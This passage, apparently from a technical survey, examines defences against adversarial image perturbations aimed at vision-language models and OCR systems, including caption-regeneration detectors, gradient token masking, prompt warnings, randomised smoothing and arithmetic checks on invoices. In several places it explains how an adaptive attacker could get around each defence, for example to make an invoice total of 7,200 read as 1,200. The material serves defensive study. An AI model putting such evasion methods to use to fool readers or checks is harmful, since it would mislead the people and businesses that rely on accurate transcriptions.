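Document readers are more varied. Song and Shmatikov's perturbations for Tesseract failed on other OCR programs, and Chen and Xu's attack on a Chinese line recogniser transferred to Tesseract on at most a fifth of the lines. Pairing a classic OCR engine with an end-to-end model may therefore work better than pairing two VLMs. In both tests, however, the attacker targeted only one reader.

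### Redrawing the picture and masking tokens

MirrorCheck, a detector from 2024, feeds an image's caption to a text-to-image generator and uses an image encoder to compare the result with the original. If a picture of a stop sign has received the caption "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed", the generated image shows a teddy bear, and its low similarity to the original should reveal the attack.

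This defence works only if the perturbation doesn't also fool the encoder that compares the two images. If the encoder places the stop sign close to a teddy bear, the drawing would seem to confirm the caption. An adaptive attacker can aim for this, as in the attack on the CLIP filter for training data. Even without such an attack, small errors are harder to detect, since a drawing of a blue dirt bike may be similar enough to a photo of a red motorcycle to pass. The method is even less suited to documents, because a transcription doesn't determine a page's layout and one changed digit barely affects an image embedding.

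Another approach removes the part of the image that carries the attack. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took an image perturbed to make Qwen2-VL output a particular string. They zeroed out short runs of the image's tokens, the pieces of the embedding that the language model receives. Zeroing most runs made no clear difference, but zeroing certain narrow ones sharply reduced the attack's success rate.

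Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, looks for those tokens before the model answers:

1. Run the model until it has computed h, the internal state from which it predicts the first word.
2. Give each image token a score for how strongly a small change to it would alter the length of h.
3. Replace the k tokens with the highest scores with zeros, then generate the answer.

The method uses h because the first word can be uninformative. If the false answer and the ordinary one both begin with "A", the probability of "A" is little help in identifying which tokens carry the attack.

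Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that masking reduced attack success rates to near zero with little extra computation and preserved performance on MM-Vet, a set of general visual questions. They made their test images with existing attacks, including the manipulation attack by Wang, Wang and colleagues, none of which was designed to survive masking. An attacker who knows about the defence could include the masking step in the loss and look for a perturbation that spreads its effect over more tokens.

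Those attacks also mostly target particular outputs. An attack that shifts the whole embedding, as in the tank and ambulance example, may leave few correct tokens to rely on. Masking could itself cause errors on a page of text. DeepSeek-OCR encodes roughly ten text tokens in each visual token, so masking one visual token could remove several words.

### Warnings in the prompt

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt could protect LLaVA's captions. They gave the model already attacked images along with one of four prompts: the original, a statement that the image had been altered, a suggestion that it might have been, or the original preceded by a random sentence or string.

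The warning worded as a suggestion helped much more than the one worded as a definite statement. But the random text helped about as much as the suggestion, so the warning's meaning can't account for most of the benefit. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think that the model attends more closely when the prompt is hard to relate to the image. A simpler explanation is that the perturbation was tuned to one prompt, so any change to that prompt made it less effective. Rephrasing the question also helped when the task was to answer questions about pictures.

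The simpler explanation fits the earlier tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, in which changing the question often defeated attacks fitted to one prompt, but rarely those designed to work with other questions too. An attacker who knows or guesses the warning can include it when computing the perturbation. An embedding attack such as VISTA-Proxy does not need this step. A warning is easy to add, but it does not justify accepting a caption.

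### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

None of these defences can rule out a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing can, within limits. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all noisy copies would get the winning label, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

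R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so p = 0.99 gives 2.33.

With σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers perturbations with an L2 norm of up to R = 1.16. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 gives a norm of 388/255, or 1.52, which is outside the guarantee. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. R then rises to 1.91, which is enough to cover a change of 1/255 to every value but not 2/255. O-Attack allows a norm of up to 24.3.

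This method's vote works poorly for free text because a hundred noisy copies of a photograph might produce a hundred different accurate captions, each with one vote. A developer can instead ask a question with a few possible answers, such as whether the motorcycle is red or blue, and certify the answer. The guarantee then covers only that question, and it means only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer on the clean picture remains wrong.

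Noise with σ = 0.5, a standard deviation of half the brightness range, would also obscure small print. Captioning 100,000 copies of a single image would cost $150 at the $1.50 per 1,000 captions that Google charged in the mislabelling study.

### Checks that don't rely on vision

Documents contain information that a program can check without using the page image. Suppose an invoice lists items at 700 and 300, a subtotal of 1,000, tax of 200 and a total of 1,200. If an attack changes only the total, to 7,200, the figures no longer add up and the program can reject them. To pass the check, the attacker could change four fields, making the first item 5,700, the subtotal 6,000, the tax 1,200 and the total 7,200, but the first item and the tax would each need an extra digit.

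Pintore and colleagues' attack on Donut almost always failed when it targeted as few as two answers. An attacker may have more control over other document-reading models, so figures that add up don't prove the transcription is right.

Arithmetic checks can't detect changes to a name, a due date or the word "not". Many account numbers include check digits that expose a random misreading, but an attacker would choose a complete and valid number. The program should compare the account number with the supplier's number on file, and the total with the company's own purchase order, because a false transcription can't alter either record.

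If the supplier sends the invoice as structured data, no software has to read it from pixels, so the perturbation has nothing to act on. The text layer of a PDF is less reliable, because the sender controls it and can make it differ from the visible page. A digital signature shows who sent the data and that nobody has changed it since, though not that the sender is honest.

Human review suits this threat well because a person looking at the page still reads the correct amount. The reviewer has to see the relevant part of the page next to the transcribed value, since the value alone looks normal. For a company with 10,000 invoices a month, reviewing the largest 5% at 30 seconds each would take about four hours. But if the software ranks invoices by their transcribed totals, an attack that makes it read 7,200 as 1,200 moves the invoice out of the reviewed group. Reviewing a random sample of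 the smaller invoices would give the company some chance of finding it.
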